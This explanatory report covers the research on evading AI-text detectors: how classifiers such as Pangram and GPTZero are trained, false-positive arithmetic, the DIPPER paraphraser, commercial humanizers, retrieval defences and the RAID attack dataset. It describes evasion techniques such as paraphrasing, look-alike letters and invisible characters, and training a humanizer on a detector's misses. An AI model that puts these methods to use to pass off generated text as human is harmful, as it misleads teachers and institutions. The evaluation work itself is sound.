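# Publishing methods and datasets for evading AI detectors

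## How detectors learn, and who can use a published evasion method

An AI detector classifies a text, image or video as made by a generative AI model or by a person. Universities run detectors on student essays, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web is now AI-generated. An evasion method changes AI-made content so that a detector classifies it as human-made. For text, the usual tool is a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI-generated prose for this purpose and is often sold by subscription.

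Some researchers publish methods for evading AI detectors, or datasets of samples that evade them. Companies that build detectors can train on these releases, and so can companies that sell humanizers. Which side gains more depends on how detectors learn, what the researchers released, and how quickly each side can use it.

### Training a detector

Most text detectors are supervised classifiers, meaning neural networks that learn from labeled examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company Pangram Labs trains its detector. Pangram starts with about 28 million human documents, mostly product reviews, books and scientific papers, with only 23,000 pieces of student writing. All of them date from 2021 or earlier, to limit the amount of AI text mislabeled as human.

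For each human text in the training set, a language model then writes a "mirror", which matches the original in topic and length. To mirror a student essay, Emi and Spero ask a model for a good title for that essay, then for an essay of the same length under that title. Without this matching, the classifier could learn to separate human from AI text by subject and length alone, for example if the human texts were short restaurant reviews and the AI texts were long essays on climate policy. Emi and Spero also remove stock openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network would otherwise learn to look only for those.

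The network gives each text a score, and training adjusts its weights until AI texts score high and human texts score low. Random examples stop helping at around 40,000 per kind of writing, because most of them are easy. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network over the large human pool, collected the texts it wrongly flagged, generated mirrors of them, and trained again with these examples added. On human texts kept out of training, the share wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Because a detector learns more from examples it gets wrong, the AI texts it misses are also useful for training, and a published set of evading samples is a ready supply of them.

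Supervised classifiers learn from examples, and they often do worse on text unlike their training data, as *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) notes. But when Emi and Spero kept all email out of training, their detector still wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the messages in the Enron archive, a large public collection of company email. After they trained it on most of that archive, it made no errors on the 1,000 messages they had held back.

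Statistical detectors need no labelled training set. They use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, on the assumption that machine prose follows a model's predictions more closely than human prose does. Binoculars, a well-known example, compares the predictions of two models. Releasing evading samples does little to improve such a detector, because it has no training set to add them to. It can also become outdated as new language models appear. When Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested detectors on text from late-2025 language models, Binoculars caught 41.9% of the AI essays and 1.8% of the AI peer reviews, while the trained GPTZero detector caught 99.7% of each. GPTZero's own staff ran the comparison, using Binoculars with Llama 2 models that were by then more than two years old.

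With watermarking, the developer of a language model builds a hidden statistical pattern into the text as the model generates it, for instance by favouring certain words. Someone who knows the pattern can then check for it. This requires the developer's cooperation, and rewriting can destroy the pattern. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) put text carrying Google's SynthID watermark through a paraphrasing model. Paraphrasing reduced the share of watermarked texts that were detected from 66.5% to 1.5%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts.

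### Thresholds and false accusations

A score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four detectors, set out the definitions. If *s* is the score and *τ* the threshold, the detector flags every text with *s* ≥ *τ*. Two numbers describe the result:

- the detection rate, Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | AI-made), is the share of AI texts that the detector flags;
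- the false positive rate, Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | human-made), is the share of human texts that it flags.

Raising a detector's threshold lowers both its detection rate and its false positive rate, or leaves one of them unchanged. A detection rate means little on its own, because a program that flagged everything would reach 100%. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, set the threshold to meet that cap, and then compare detection rates.

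A threshold that keeps false positives under a cap on one collection of texts may not do so on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On control pages from the web, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These figures somewhat overstate the error, because the study counted any AI text among the control pages as a false positive. Editing can also make a detector flag more human writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Binoculars flagged 1% of human documents in their original form and 14% of them after paraphrasing.

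When few people cheat, even a low false positive rate can make most accusations false. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, measured realistic rates by running two commercial detectors on essays submitted to an American master's program before applicants could have made any real use of ChatGPT. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, depending on the year. Pangram's "AI" label did as well or better, but including its "mixed" label raised the rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

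Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 99 of its 189 flags, or 52%, are wrong. In general, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*], where *b* is the share of essays that are AI-written, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

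| AI-written essays among 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 90 | 277 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,700 | 7 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 2.8% | 2,700 | 196 | 7% |

The lower rows are closer to the program that Isley and colleagues studied, where GPTZero flagged 29% of essays in 2025. But each applicant there submitted at least five essays, so an applicant was more likely to be wrongly flagged than any single essay. In the 2022 cycle, the loosest Pangram setting wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants. A detector maker who accepts more false positives to catch more humanized text shifts the harm onto honest writers.

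### What researchers can release

The least that anyone can publish is a finding that some kind of text gets past detectors, with no data for anyone to train on. Detector makers learn from it where to test, schools learn to put less trust in a result that flags nothing, and would-be evaders learn where to look.

A skilled reader can rebuild a method from its description with some work. GPTZero's engineers took a published attack that swaps words in a text and ran it against their own detector to produce training examples. The version they used needs the detector's internal weights, which only the company has. The description was therefore more useful to GPTZero than to an evader, but it would have been equally useful to both if the weights had been public.

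With working code or trained model weights, readers don't have to rebuild the method themselves. They can produce as many evading texts as their computing resources allow, from any source text. A student with modest technical skill can use such a program the same day, and a detector maker can run it across an entire training database. Adam and colleagues use two published paraphrasing models to rewrite a randomly chosen portion of the AI texts in their training data, and they change the proportion from one version of the detector to the next.

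A student cannot use a dataset of evading samples to disguise an essay, because it only contains existing texts. A detector maker can train on it immediately, and GPTZero regularly collects public datasets of human and AI text for this purpose. A humanizer maker would first have to train a rewriting model on the samples, which is practical mainly when the dataset also includes the original of each rewritten text. Datasets also become outdated as newer language models replace the ones that generated their text.

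### Who can train on it

Detector makers, humanizer makers, and language-model makers who simply want more natural prose can all train on a release. Paired texts are valuable to all three, for example an AI-written paragraph and a human paragraph with the same content. A detector maker labels one "AI" and the other "human" and trains a classifier on them. A humanizer maker trains a model to turn the AI paragraph into the human one. A language-model maker trains its model to prefer the human paragraph. If the second paragraph is humanized AI text instead, the detector maker changes its label, and the other two can use the pair as before.

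Masrour and colleagues at Pangram used their own detector's errors to train a humanizer, as a humanizer maker might. They gathered humanized texts that the detector had wrongly classified as human, paired each with its AI original, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the pairs. The resulting humanizer cut the detection rate from 100% to 93.2% at the default threshold. This was a small gain in evasion, though the detector had already been trained on other humanizers' output. The rewriting also hurt fluency. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the rewritten passage more fluent than the original in only 14% of comparisons.

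A 2024 experiment by Charlotte Nicks and colleagues, which Masrour and colleagues summarize, is evidence that language-model makers can use a published evasion method. Nicks's team collected pairs of AI texts in which a detector had flagged one and passed the other, then trained a language model to prefer the kind that passed. A developer with no wish to deceive anyone could therefore weaken detection merely by training on the more human-sounding half of a public dataset, though the experiment doesn't establish that any commercial developer trains its models this way.

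### From release to updated detector

To train against a published evasion method, a detector maker first needs samples of its output. If the release includes code or data, getting them takes some computing time or a download. If the method is part of a commercial humanizer, the detector maker has to buy samples, and most humanizers cap how much text customers can process each month. Masrour and colleagues bought a basic one-month subscription to each humanizer they sampled. Humanized text made up about 0.68% of their final training data, and they repeated it 18 times to give it more weight.

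The next step is to label the texts, and the right label isn't obvious when a humanizer has rewritten something a person wrote. Masrour and colleagues labelled such texts human, so that the network would learn to ignore the humanizer's traces and look for signs of the original author. When they left these texts out, the detector caught slightly less of the humanized AI text.

Training requires specialized hardware (eight high-end Nvidia processors, in Pangram's case), but the larger drawback can be lower accuracy on ordinary text. Adam and colleagues warn that training on attacks is known to cause this, and they check for it during development. In Pangram's tests at the default threshold, training on humanized text raised the detection rate on such text from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false positive rate on human essays from 0.27% to 3.40%. When both versions were set to a 5% false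 positive rate, detection rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%, which suggests that much of the improvement at the default threshold came from the detector becoming more likely to flag any text.

Companies differ a great deal in how quickly they update their detectors to catch new evasion methods. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* (Adam and Cui) reports that GPTZero released 15 versions of its detector in 2025, partly in response to new humanizing techniques. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, moved more slowly. According to the release notes in its *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin added detection of "word spinners", which paraphrase AI text, in December 2023, and detection of humanizers on 27 August 2025. In its announcement that day, Turnitin (2025) dated the rise of humanizers to the previous two years. The company may not have spent all of that time developing the feature.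 It may have started late, and earlier versions may already have caught some humanized text.

Turnitin also does not rescore old reports when it updates its detector. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff to resubmit any essay checked before 27 August if they wanted the new detection applied. After another update that autumn, the university's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that a draft and a final submission might receive different scores because the detector had changed in between. An evader has to pass only once, on the day of submission, so each week between a method's release and the matching update lets through essays that may never be rechecked.

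Humanizer makers also update their products in response to detectors. On 1 September 2025, the founder of one such company told a customer on AppSumo's sales page, *Humanize AI* (2025), that a new version would come out the next day. The customer had quoted the company's explanation that many detectors had updated in recent weeks. The founder admitted that the current version did not get past Turnitin and said the company was prioritizing four other detectors because they had the most users. A seller's remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view of Jabarian and Imas, who expect a continuing arms race and call for regular public audits.

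### Leakage, and the question it raises

Evasion methods or their output can end up in a detector's training data, as when Pangram bought humanized text. A detector's training texts or verdicts can also end up in the training data of an evasion tool, as in Pangram's experiment with GPT-4o. A single public dataset can be used to train both detectors and evasion tools.

Test-set leakage occurs when the texts used to evaluate a detector, or near copies of them, are in its training data, so that its score overstates how well it will do on new material. Published attack datasets are especially prone to this. High detection rates on attacks seen in training may be weak evidence of how well a detector will catch unseen ones. Emi and Spero copied some of their test texts by hand from individual websites because they suspected that rival detectors had trained on the common public collections. *The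 uneven rise of AI-generated web content* left out any evaluation set that overlapped with a detector's training data.

Outsiders can't easily rule out overlap between a detector's training data and the texts used to test it. After Jabarian and Imas published their audit, GPTZero ran a later version of its detector on the same texts and reported a detection rate of 99.3%. GPTZero trains on datasets from each of the audit's domains. It may have trained on some of the same human passages, since the audit took them from well-known public sources, but the shared domains don't prove that it did. Vendors' own tests also call for care, because Pangram's 2024 benchmark and GPTZero's current one each rank the vendor's own detector above the other's.

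A release helps detection more than evasion if detectors catch a larger share of evading text after publication than they would have without it, at the same false positive rate and on both seen and unseen attacks. The outcome depends largely on what each side already had. If humanizer makers knew the method and detector makers could get only the samples that a month's subscription provides, publication mostly closes a gap in the detector makers' knowledge. But publishing a method nobody was using gives evaders a working tool for at least as long as the slowest detector takes to retrain.

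## A released paraphraser, commercial humanizers and the detectors trained on them

### DIPPER and the retrieval defence

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents both an evasion method and a proposed defence. The method is DIPPER, a model with 11 billion parameters that rewrites whole paragraphs and lets the user choose how heavily to change them. The team trained it on pairs of paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same content in different words. They released the model, the data and the code.

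The paraphraser DIPPER was tested against five detectors, each set to a false positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT, a statistical detector, caught 70.3% of texts from the language model GPT-2 XL before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest rewriting. Detection of watermarked text fell from 100% to 57.2%. Other detectors missed most texts even before paraphrasing. GPTZero, then only months old, caught 13.9% of the unparaphrased GPT-2 texts. OpenAI's own classifier caught 30.0% of texts from the newer GPT-3.5 before paraphrasing and 15.6% after. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. DIPPER's success against these early detectors is weak evidence that it would evade later ones.

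The proposed defence, retrieval, doesn't depend on writing style. The company that runs a language model stores every text the model produces. When a teacher submits an essay *y*, a search program compares it with each stored text *y*ᵢ and keeps the highest similarity:

score(*y*) = maxᵢ sim(*y*, *y*ᵢ)

If the score exceeds a threshold *T*, the program reports the essay as AI-made. An unaltered copy scores 1. A paraphrase scores lower, but it keeps the content of its source, so it should still match that source better than an independent human essay matches anything in the store. Krishna and colleagues found that BM25, an older search-engine formula that compares words, worked better than a neural network that compares meanings.

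With *T* set to flag 1% of human writing and 1 million stored texts, retrieval caught 98.3% of paraphrased book passages and 90.0% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. With 15 million stored texts, it caught 97.3% and 80.4%. A bigger store contains more texts that resemble a human essay by chance, and a popular chatbot would soon fill a store far larger than any the team tested. Retrieval also needed about 50 words to work well, and it caught under a quarter of 20-word paraphrases.

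Storage is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output at the time would take up 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. The larger problem is that each company can search only its own model's output, and people who run an open model on their own computers leave no central record. Every query also reveals a little about what other customers have generated, so the team suggested giving access only to trusted users such as teachers and answering only yes or no. Retrieval can also wrongly flag a famous human text, such as the Gettysburg Address, if the model has reproduced it from its training data.

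Retrieval has one advantage over a trained classifier. Only the company has the stored texts, so an evader can't rebuild the detector and practise against it.

The joint release helped evasion more than detection. Anyone with suitable hardware could run DIPPER immediately, but the defence had no effect until a language-model company chose to build it. Independent detector makers couldn't build it because they don't have the models' past outputs.

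### Did DIPPER start the humanizer market?

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues write that the DIPPER finding "gave rise to an explosion" of humanizers. The dates are consistent with this claim, since DIPPER appeared in March 2023 and Turnitin's announcement of August 2025 placed the rise of humanizers in the previous two years. But ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and GPTZero since January 2023, so students already had a tool for writing essays and a reason to disguise the result. Also in March 2023, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge, another research team evaded detectors with older paraphrasing models that worked sentence by sentence.

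People used word spinners, which swap in synonyms, to disguise plagiarism before AI-written essays existed, according to a blog post by Bradley Emi, a co-author of *DAMAGE* (Pangram, 2025).

The audit in *DAMAGE* doesn't connect any commercial product to DIPPER. When Masrour and colleagues asked some humanizers for their instructions, the replies showed that these tools were ordinary language models prompted to write conversationally or at a college level. Other tools seemed to substitute words using a dictionary. DIPPER may well have publicized the idea of paraphrasing, but the evidence doesn't establish that it created the market for humanizers.

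DIPPER's use in testing and improving detectors is better documented. Krishna and colleagues list eight later studies that used it to test detection methods. Pangram also judged DIPPER's output good enough to train on.

### What Pangram trained on

Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 tools into three tiers by the quality of their rewriting, regardless of how well they evaded detection. Eight tools, including DIPPER, Grammarly, Quillbot and StealthGPT, kept most of the meaning and tone. Four produced noticeably worse prose. The seven in the bottom tier often damaged the text badly, with invented citations, rows of question marks or nonsensical sentences. Undetectable AI, one of the seven, introduced typos and wrote at an elementary-school level.

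GPT-4o, judging fluency, preferred the rewritten passage to the original in 26% of comparisons for the top tier of tools, 15% for the middle tier and 3% for the bottom tier.

The team then trained two detectors, one without humanized text in its training data and one with it. To make the humanized text, they took educational web pages, generated an AI counterpart of each, and ran both versions through top-tier humanizers. They cut the results into pieces of about 300 words and labelled the rewritten human pages as human. Humanized text had a 0.68% share of the training data and was repeated 18-fold. If that share was measured before the repetition, humanized text made up roughly 11% of what the network was trained on.

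They also trained variants to find out which of these choices mattered. The table gives the results on student essays.

| Humanized text in training | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at default threshold | False positives at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | 73.07% | 0.27% |
| Top-tier tools (the final detector) | 98.26% | 97.47% | about 3.4% |
| Tools from all tiers | 98.92% | 98.93% | 6.0% |
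| Top-tier tools, AI originals only | 96.83% | 95.60% | 3.2% |

The gain looks much larger at the default threshold than at a fixed false positive rate because the first detector's scores already separated most humanized texts from human essays, but its default threshold was too high for humanized text. It scored 27% of humanized texts below the default threshold of 0.5, though most of those scores were still higher than those of nearly all human essays. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of human essays caught most of the humanized texts it had missed.

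Training on humanized text raised the scores of such text above 0.5, but it also raised the scores of some human essays. It also helped the detector separate humanized text from human writing, cutting the share of humanized texts missed at a 5% false positive rate from 4.26% to 1.74%. Masrour and colleagues compared the detectors on humanized text only at that rate and at the default settings, so a school that tolerates only 0.5% or 1% false positives can't tell from these results how much it would gain.

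The same distinction applies to their decision to leave out the low-quality tools, whose inclusion raised false positives at the default threshold from about 3.4% to 6.0%. But at the 5% setting, the detector trained on all tiers caught slightly more humanized text than the final one, though the difference was within the margin of error. A higher default threshold might have prevented the extra false positives without discarding the samples.

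Pangram's detector had most of its lead over other detectors before it was trained on humanized samples. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 95.7% of the humanized essays before that training, while GPTZero caught 60.0% and Binoculars 28.2%. Pangram chose the essays and ran the comparison, but it also tested its own first detector on them, and training on humanized samples added far less than the detector's existing 36-point lead over GPTZero.

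Masrour and colleagues also say that their detector works on humanizers that were not in its training data. Their main result is limited evidence for this, because they restricted the experiments to the tier of tools that supplied the training data. Their attack on their own detector, using a humanizer trained on text the detector had missed, is a better test. The detector caught 93.2% of the 2,000 humanized essays at its default threshold and all of them at the threshold that gave 5% false positives. This was a single round of attack, and a humanizer company could collect the remaining misses and train again.

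### Vendor figures and outside tests

In August 2025 Pangram published new figures for 20 humanizers and paraphrasers. Its detector caught every sample from ten of them, 97.6% of DIPPER's output and 95.6% of StealthGPT's. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for Undetectable AI. The company didn't give sample sizes or a false positive rate for the test. It said most of the texts the detector missed were too garbled to pass as English. It also said some of its internal models caught nearly all humanized text, but that it didn't release them because they flagged too much human writing.

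An outside audit by Jabarian and Imas that same month supported Pangram's findings about StealthGPT. They ran all their AI-written passages, including reviews, blog posts, news, novel excerpts and résumés, through StealthGPT. Pangram missed 0% to 5% of them, depending on the kind of text and the model that wrote it. It missed none of the novel excerpts or résumés and did worst on short product reviews. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

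StealthGPT belonged to the top tier in Pangram's own audit, so Pangram had probably trained its detector on StealthGPT's output. The choice of threshold may also have affected the ranking. Jabarian and Imas fitted a separate threshold for each detector and kind of text, using passages that no one had humanized. For blog posts, novels and résumés, GPTZero's fitted threshold was at or near the maximum score of 1. If they kept those thresholds for the humanized passages, a small drop in GPTZero's score would have counted as a miss. But Pangram's threshold for novels was just as high, and it still caught all the humanized novel passages.

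A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) reported nearly the opposite result for Pangram. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the full article as context, and one newly written from the article. They then ran these versions through version 11 of Undetectable AI. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 96.6% to 98.5% of the humanized versions and GPTZero missed about 96%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so both had very low false positive rates.

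| Test | Text | Humanizer | Detector | Humanized text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, August 2025 | unspecified | StealthGPT | Pangram | 4.4% |
| Pangram, August 2025 | unspecified | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 9.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas, August 2025 | six everyday genres | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas, August 2025 | six everyday genres | StealthGPT | GPTZero | 26–77% |
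| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | academic abstracts | Undetectable AI v11 | Pangram 3.2 | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | academic abstracts | Undetectable AI v11 | GPTZero | 96% |

Labels explain only a small part of the difference. Karr and colleagues counted every Gemini version as AI-made, including abstracts that a person had written and Gemini had only polished. Many people would not call it a miss when a detector fails to flag a polished abstract. Before humanization, Pangram missed 20% to 36% of the abstracts that Gemini had polished without seeing the article, but under 3% of those Gemini had written from scratch.

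The labels matter much less after humanization. Pangram flagged at most 3.4% of the humanized texts, which were split equally among the three versions. Even if Gemini had written every flagged text from scratch, Pangram would have caught only about 10% of the texts in that group. The equivalent limit for GPTZero is 12%.

The tool's version is a more likely explanation. Version 11 may write quite differently from the product that Masrour and colleagues audited. Pangram's detector had changed too. Pangram left Undetectable AI out of its 2025 training recipe because the tool wrote poorly, and it was already the tool that Pangram caught least often, but the company may have trained later versions on more tools.

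AI-written academic abstracts may also be harder to detect than the texts in the earlier tests, since Pangram missed some of the Gemini versions even before humanization. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of those that evaded detection may have been useless to an author, though a careless student might still submit them.

Undetectable AI also did poorly in a third outside test. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that tests commercial humanizers each month on AI-written essays, blog posts, emails, news articles and marketing copy. In October 2026 it covered 11 tools and 33 source texts. Seven commercial detectors gave each rewrite a probability of being human. Undetectable AI had the lowest average, 0.13, while nine of the 11 tools averaged 0.60 or higher, with a top score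 of 0.96.

That score is hard to reconcile with near-total evasion two months earlier. Seven scores that average 0.13 add up to 0.91, so the tool could not have consistently fooled more than one of the seven detectors. The leaderboard may have used another version or setting of the tool, other detectors, or texts on which the tool does worse. Results for one brand can't be carried over from abstracts to blog posts, or from one detector to another. The leaderboard also has no human-written texts of the same kinds, so it has no false positive rate to accompany its scores.

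The tool with the highest average, 0.96, was in Pangram's bottom tier in 2025, along with Undetectable AI. A detector maker that chose which tools to train on by their quality that year would have left out the tool that later became the leaderboard's strongest evader.

### What humanizing costs the user

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether facts survive humanizing. Their program extracted numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases from each source text and searched the rewrite for them. Of the 20 documents with any such details, the share in which at least one was changed or dropped ranged from 35% to 65% across the 11 commercial tools. Much of this came from reworded phrases in quotation marks, many of which were only examples or terms. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The program made some errors, and only AI systems had validated it.

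Humanizers can also add claims that were not in the original text. In an example that Jabarian and Imas reproduce, StealthGPT rewrote an AI-generated news story about a North Dakota bill and added a witness and a "recent court loss." A teacher who checks facts may therefore catch a humanized essay that a detector passes.

Across the 11 tools, Wang and colleagues found that those better at evading detectors tended to keep fewer details. The correlation was moderate, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may be no relationship.

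They also tested a free, downloadable humanizer with 12 billion parameters. On 92 passages from US government agencies, it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. The team set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human originals. Binoculars then caught 8% of the humanized passages, and RADAR, a research detector trained against a paraphraser, caught 5%. Jev, a general-purpose AI model that the team asked who had written the text, caught 57%. They didn't run any commercial detectors on these passages.

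Humanizing the AI drafts made them harder for Jev to detect but easier for Binoculars, which had caught only 5% of them beforehand. The drafts were deliberately stilted rewrites of human text, so the results may differ for ordinary AI writing.

### Turnitin's response and Grammarly's purchase

Turnitin added detection of word spinners nine months after DIPPER's release. It added detection of humanizers in August 2025, on the day Pangram published its figures for 20 tools. None of the tests above gives a separate result for Turnitin. The nearest thing to outside evidence is that the humanizer seller admitted, five days after the August update, that its product didn't get past Turnitin. To judge the update, a university would also need Turnitin's false positive rates on the same human essays before and after it.

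In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* and Engadget's *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero* described the purchase as done, but Superhuman had announced only an agreement. According to BetaKit, GPTZero has over 19 million users, and its 30 employees are to join Superhuman. Engadget called the pairing odd for a company that sells an AI writing assistant.

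Superhuman already offered both an AI detector and a paraphraser, which Grammarly introduced together in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Grammarly now also offers Humanizer, which *Make AI text sound natural with Humanizer* describes as rewriting text from Grammarly, ChatGPT or Claude to make it sound more natural. The *Humanizer user guide* lists it as available even to free subscribers. The company advertises clarity and flow, and warns that humanizers may be discouraged in some settings. Making AI text sound more human may also make it harder to detect, whatever the purpose. Pangram had already counted Grammarly's earlier paraphraser among the tools whose output it needed to detect, and reported detecting all of that output.

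Common ownership would remove the obstacles that other companies face in getting each other's data. GPTZero's engineers could train their detector on unlimited output from Grammarly's Humanizer, and Grammarly's engineers could use GPTZero's scores to train the Humanizer. Superhuman mentioned neither possibility when it announced the deal. It said it would combine GPTZero's skill at recognising AI writing with its own knowledge of how 40 million daily users write.

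## RAID: a public dataset of attacks on detectors

Pangram and GPTZero collect humanized text to train their own detectors, whereas RAID (Robust AI Detection) is a collection of attacked texts that anyone can download. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built it because most developers reported accuracy on test sets they had made themselves, so outsiders had no fair way to compare detectors.

### What the dataset contains

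The team started with about 2,000 human texts from each of eight domains: paper abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. They gave the title of each text to 11 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and asked for a text of the same kind. They also varied the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing the next word. A model can either take the most probable word each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities, with or without a penalty for words already used. The commercial models supported only two of these four strategies. The result was 509,014 AI texts alongside 14,971 human ones.

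RAID includes 11 altered copies of every text, one per attack, which brings the total to almost 6.3 million texts. Some attacks change only characters, for example by inserting invisible ones or swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. Others make small edits, such as switching to British spellings, adding common misspellings or removing articles. Two change the wording, one by swapping in synonyms and the other by running the text through DIPPER. In all 11, the evader knows nothing about the detector and gets a single attempt, so none is adaptive, meaning designed against a particular detector.

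The attack code and about 90% of the dataset, with labels, are public. For the other 10%, developers get only the texts. They run their detector on these and submit its scores, which the RAID team compares with the hidden labels. This stops developers from training on those labels. A public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately from the rest, but this depends on developers honestly reporting whether they trained on it.

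In 2024 the team tested 12 detectors, each set to flag 5% of human texts. The table gives detection rates for three of them.

| Detector | No attack | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 9.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 43.5% | 80.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% |

An attack that severely weakened one detector could have no effect on another or even improve its accuracy, so an evader needed to know which detector would check a text. Detection also varied with the language model that wrote the text. GPTZero caught 99.4% of unattacked ChatGPT texts but only 24.8% of those from the non-chat version of MPT, an open model. These figures are out of date because GPTZero has updated its detector many times.

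### The 2025 shared task

In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a shared task they ran on RAID, a contest in which research teams work on one problem with the same data. The contest tested whether a single detector could recognize text from many known domains and language models and withstand many known attacks. Every domain, model and attack in the test also appeared in the training data, and the teams had the attack code. Over three months, nine teams submitted 23 detectors.

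The organizers ranked detectors by their detection rate at a 5% false positive rate. For each detector and each domain, a search program adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of the human texts. The test set has only 200 human texts per domain, so each threshold depends on about ten of them. Using a separate threshold for each domain also makes the task easier than it is for a school that uses one setting for all student writing. The 5% rate is ten times the false positive cap that Jabarian and Imas gave as an example.

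Pangram and Leidos, an American technology contractor, shared first place. The organizers report that both scored 99.3% on unattacked texts and 97.7% on the full test, which mixed attacked and unattacked texts, though their detailed results list 99.4% for the best Leidos detector on unattacked texts. Binoculars, which the organizers ran for comparison, scored 79.0% on unattacked texts and 71.3% on the full test.

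Both winners trained on RAID. Edikala, Katsios and colleagues (2025), in *Leidos at GenAI Detection Task 3*, fine-tuned a small language model, Distil-RoBERTa, on the dataset. RAID has roughly 40 AI texts for every human one, so a detector could do well in training by calling nearly everything AI. To prevent this, the Leidos team gave errors on human texts more weight in two of its four detectors. Slides from GenAI Content Detection, the workshop that hosted the task, give the weight for class *i* as

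*w*ᵢ = *N* / (*C* · *n*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of texts, *C* the number of classes and *n*ᵢ the number of texts in class *i*. At a ratio of 40 to 1, an error on a human text counts 40 times as much as an error on an AI text.

Pangram began with a detector it had already trained on many other sources. It ran this detector on RAID's training texts, picked the 50,000 with the largest errors (under 1% of RAID's labelled AI texts), and trained again with these and their human counterparts. Emi and Spero had used the same approach in 2024 with human texts that their detector wrongly flagged.

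Paraphrasing was the hardest attack for the Pangram and Leidos detectors, which tied for first. Each missed about 8% of paraphrased texts. Pangram cleaned each text before scoring it, for example by removing invisible characters. It caught 99.3% of texts with added invisible characters, while Leidos caught 92.7%.

A detector can therefore learn a published attack well enough to catch nearly all of its output, at least on familiar kinds of text from familiar models. But the task included no attack that was new to the teams. Dugan and colleagues were unsure whether the results would extend to humanizers or heavily varied prompts.

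### Testing on an attack left out of training

To find out whether training on published attacks helps against new ones, a researcher can leave one out. For each attack *a*, this means training three versions of a detector on equal amounts of data and measuring their detection rates on *a* at the same false positive rate:

- *d*₀(*a*), after training on no attacks;
- *d*₁(*a*), after training on every attack except *a*;
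- *d*₂(*a*), after training on every attack including *a*.

The difference *d*₁ − *d*₀ measures how much other people's published attacks help a detector against a new one, and *d*₂ − *d*₁ measures how much more it helps to have samples of the new attack itself. The shared task measured only something like *d*₂. The left-out attack also has to be different enough from the others, since a second paraphraser isn't wholly new to a detector trained on the first.

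Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, measured *d*₁ on RAID. Their detector learns from only 32 human and 32 AI texts. It computes three separate probabilities for each document, based on writing style, on how predictable the words are, and on simple features such as sentence length, and then combines them. For each test, they left one attack and one language model out of training.

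They scored the detector only at false positive rates up to 1%. On their scale, *s* = 0.5 means the detector catches almost nothing and 1 means it catches everything. The lowest values in their results suggest that they used the standard scaling. If so, the average detection rate over those false positive rates is roughly 2*s* − 1.

| Attack left out of training | News | Reddit | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
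| Misspellings | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.984 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.714 |
| Paraphrase | 0.880 | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| Synonyms | 0.943 | 0.560 | 0.601 |

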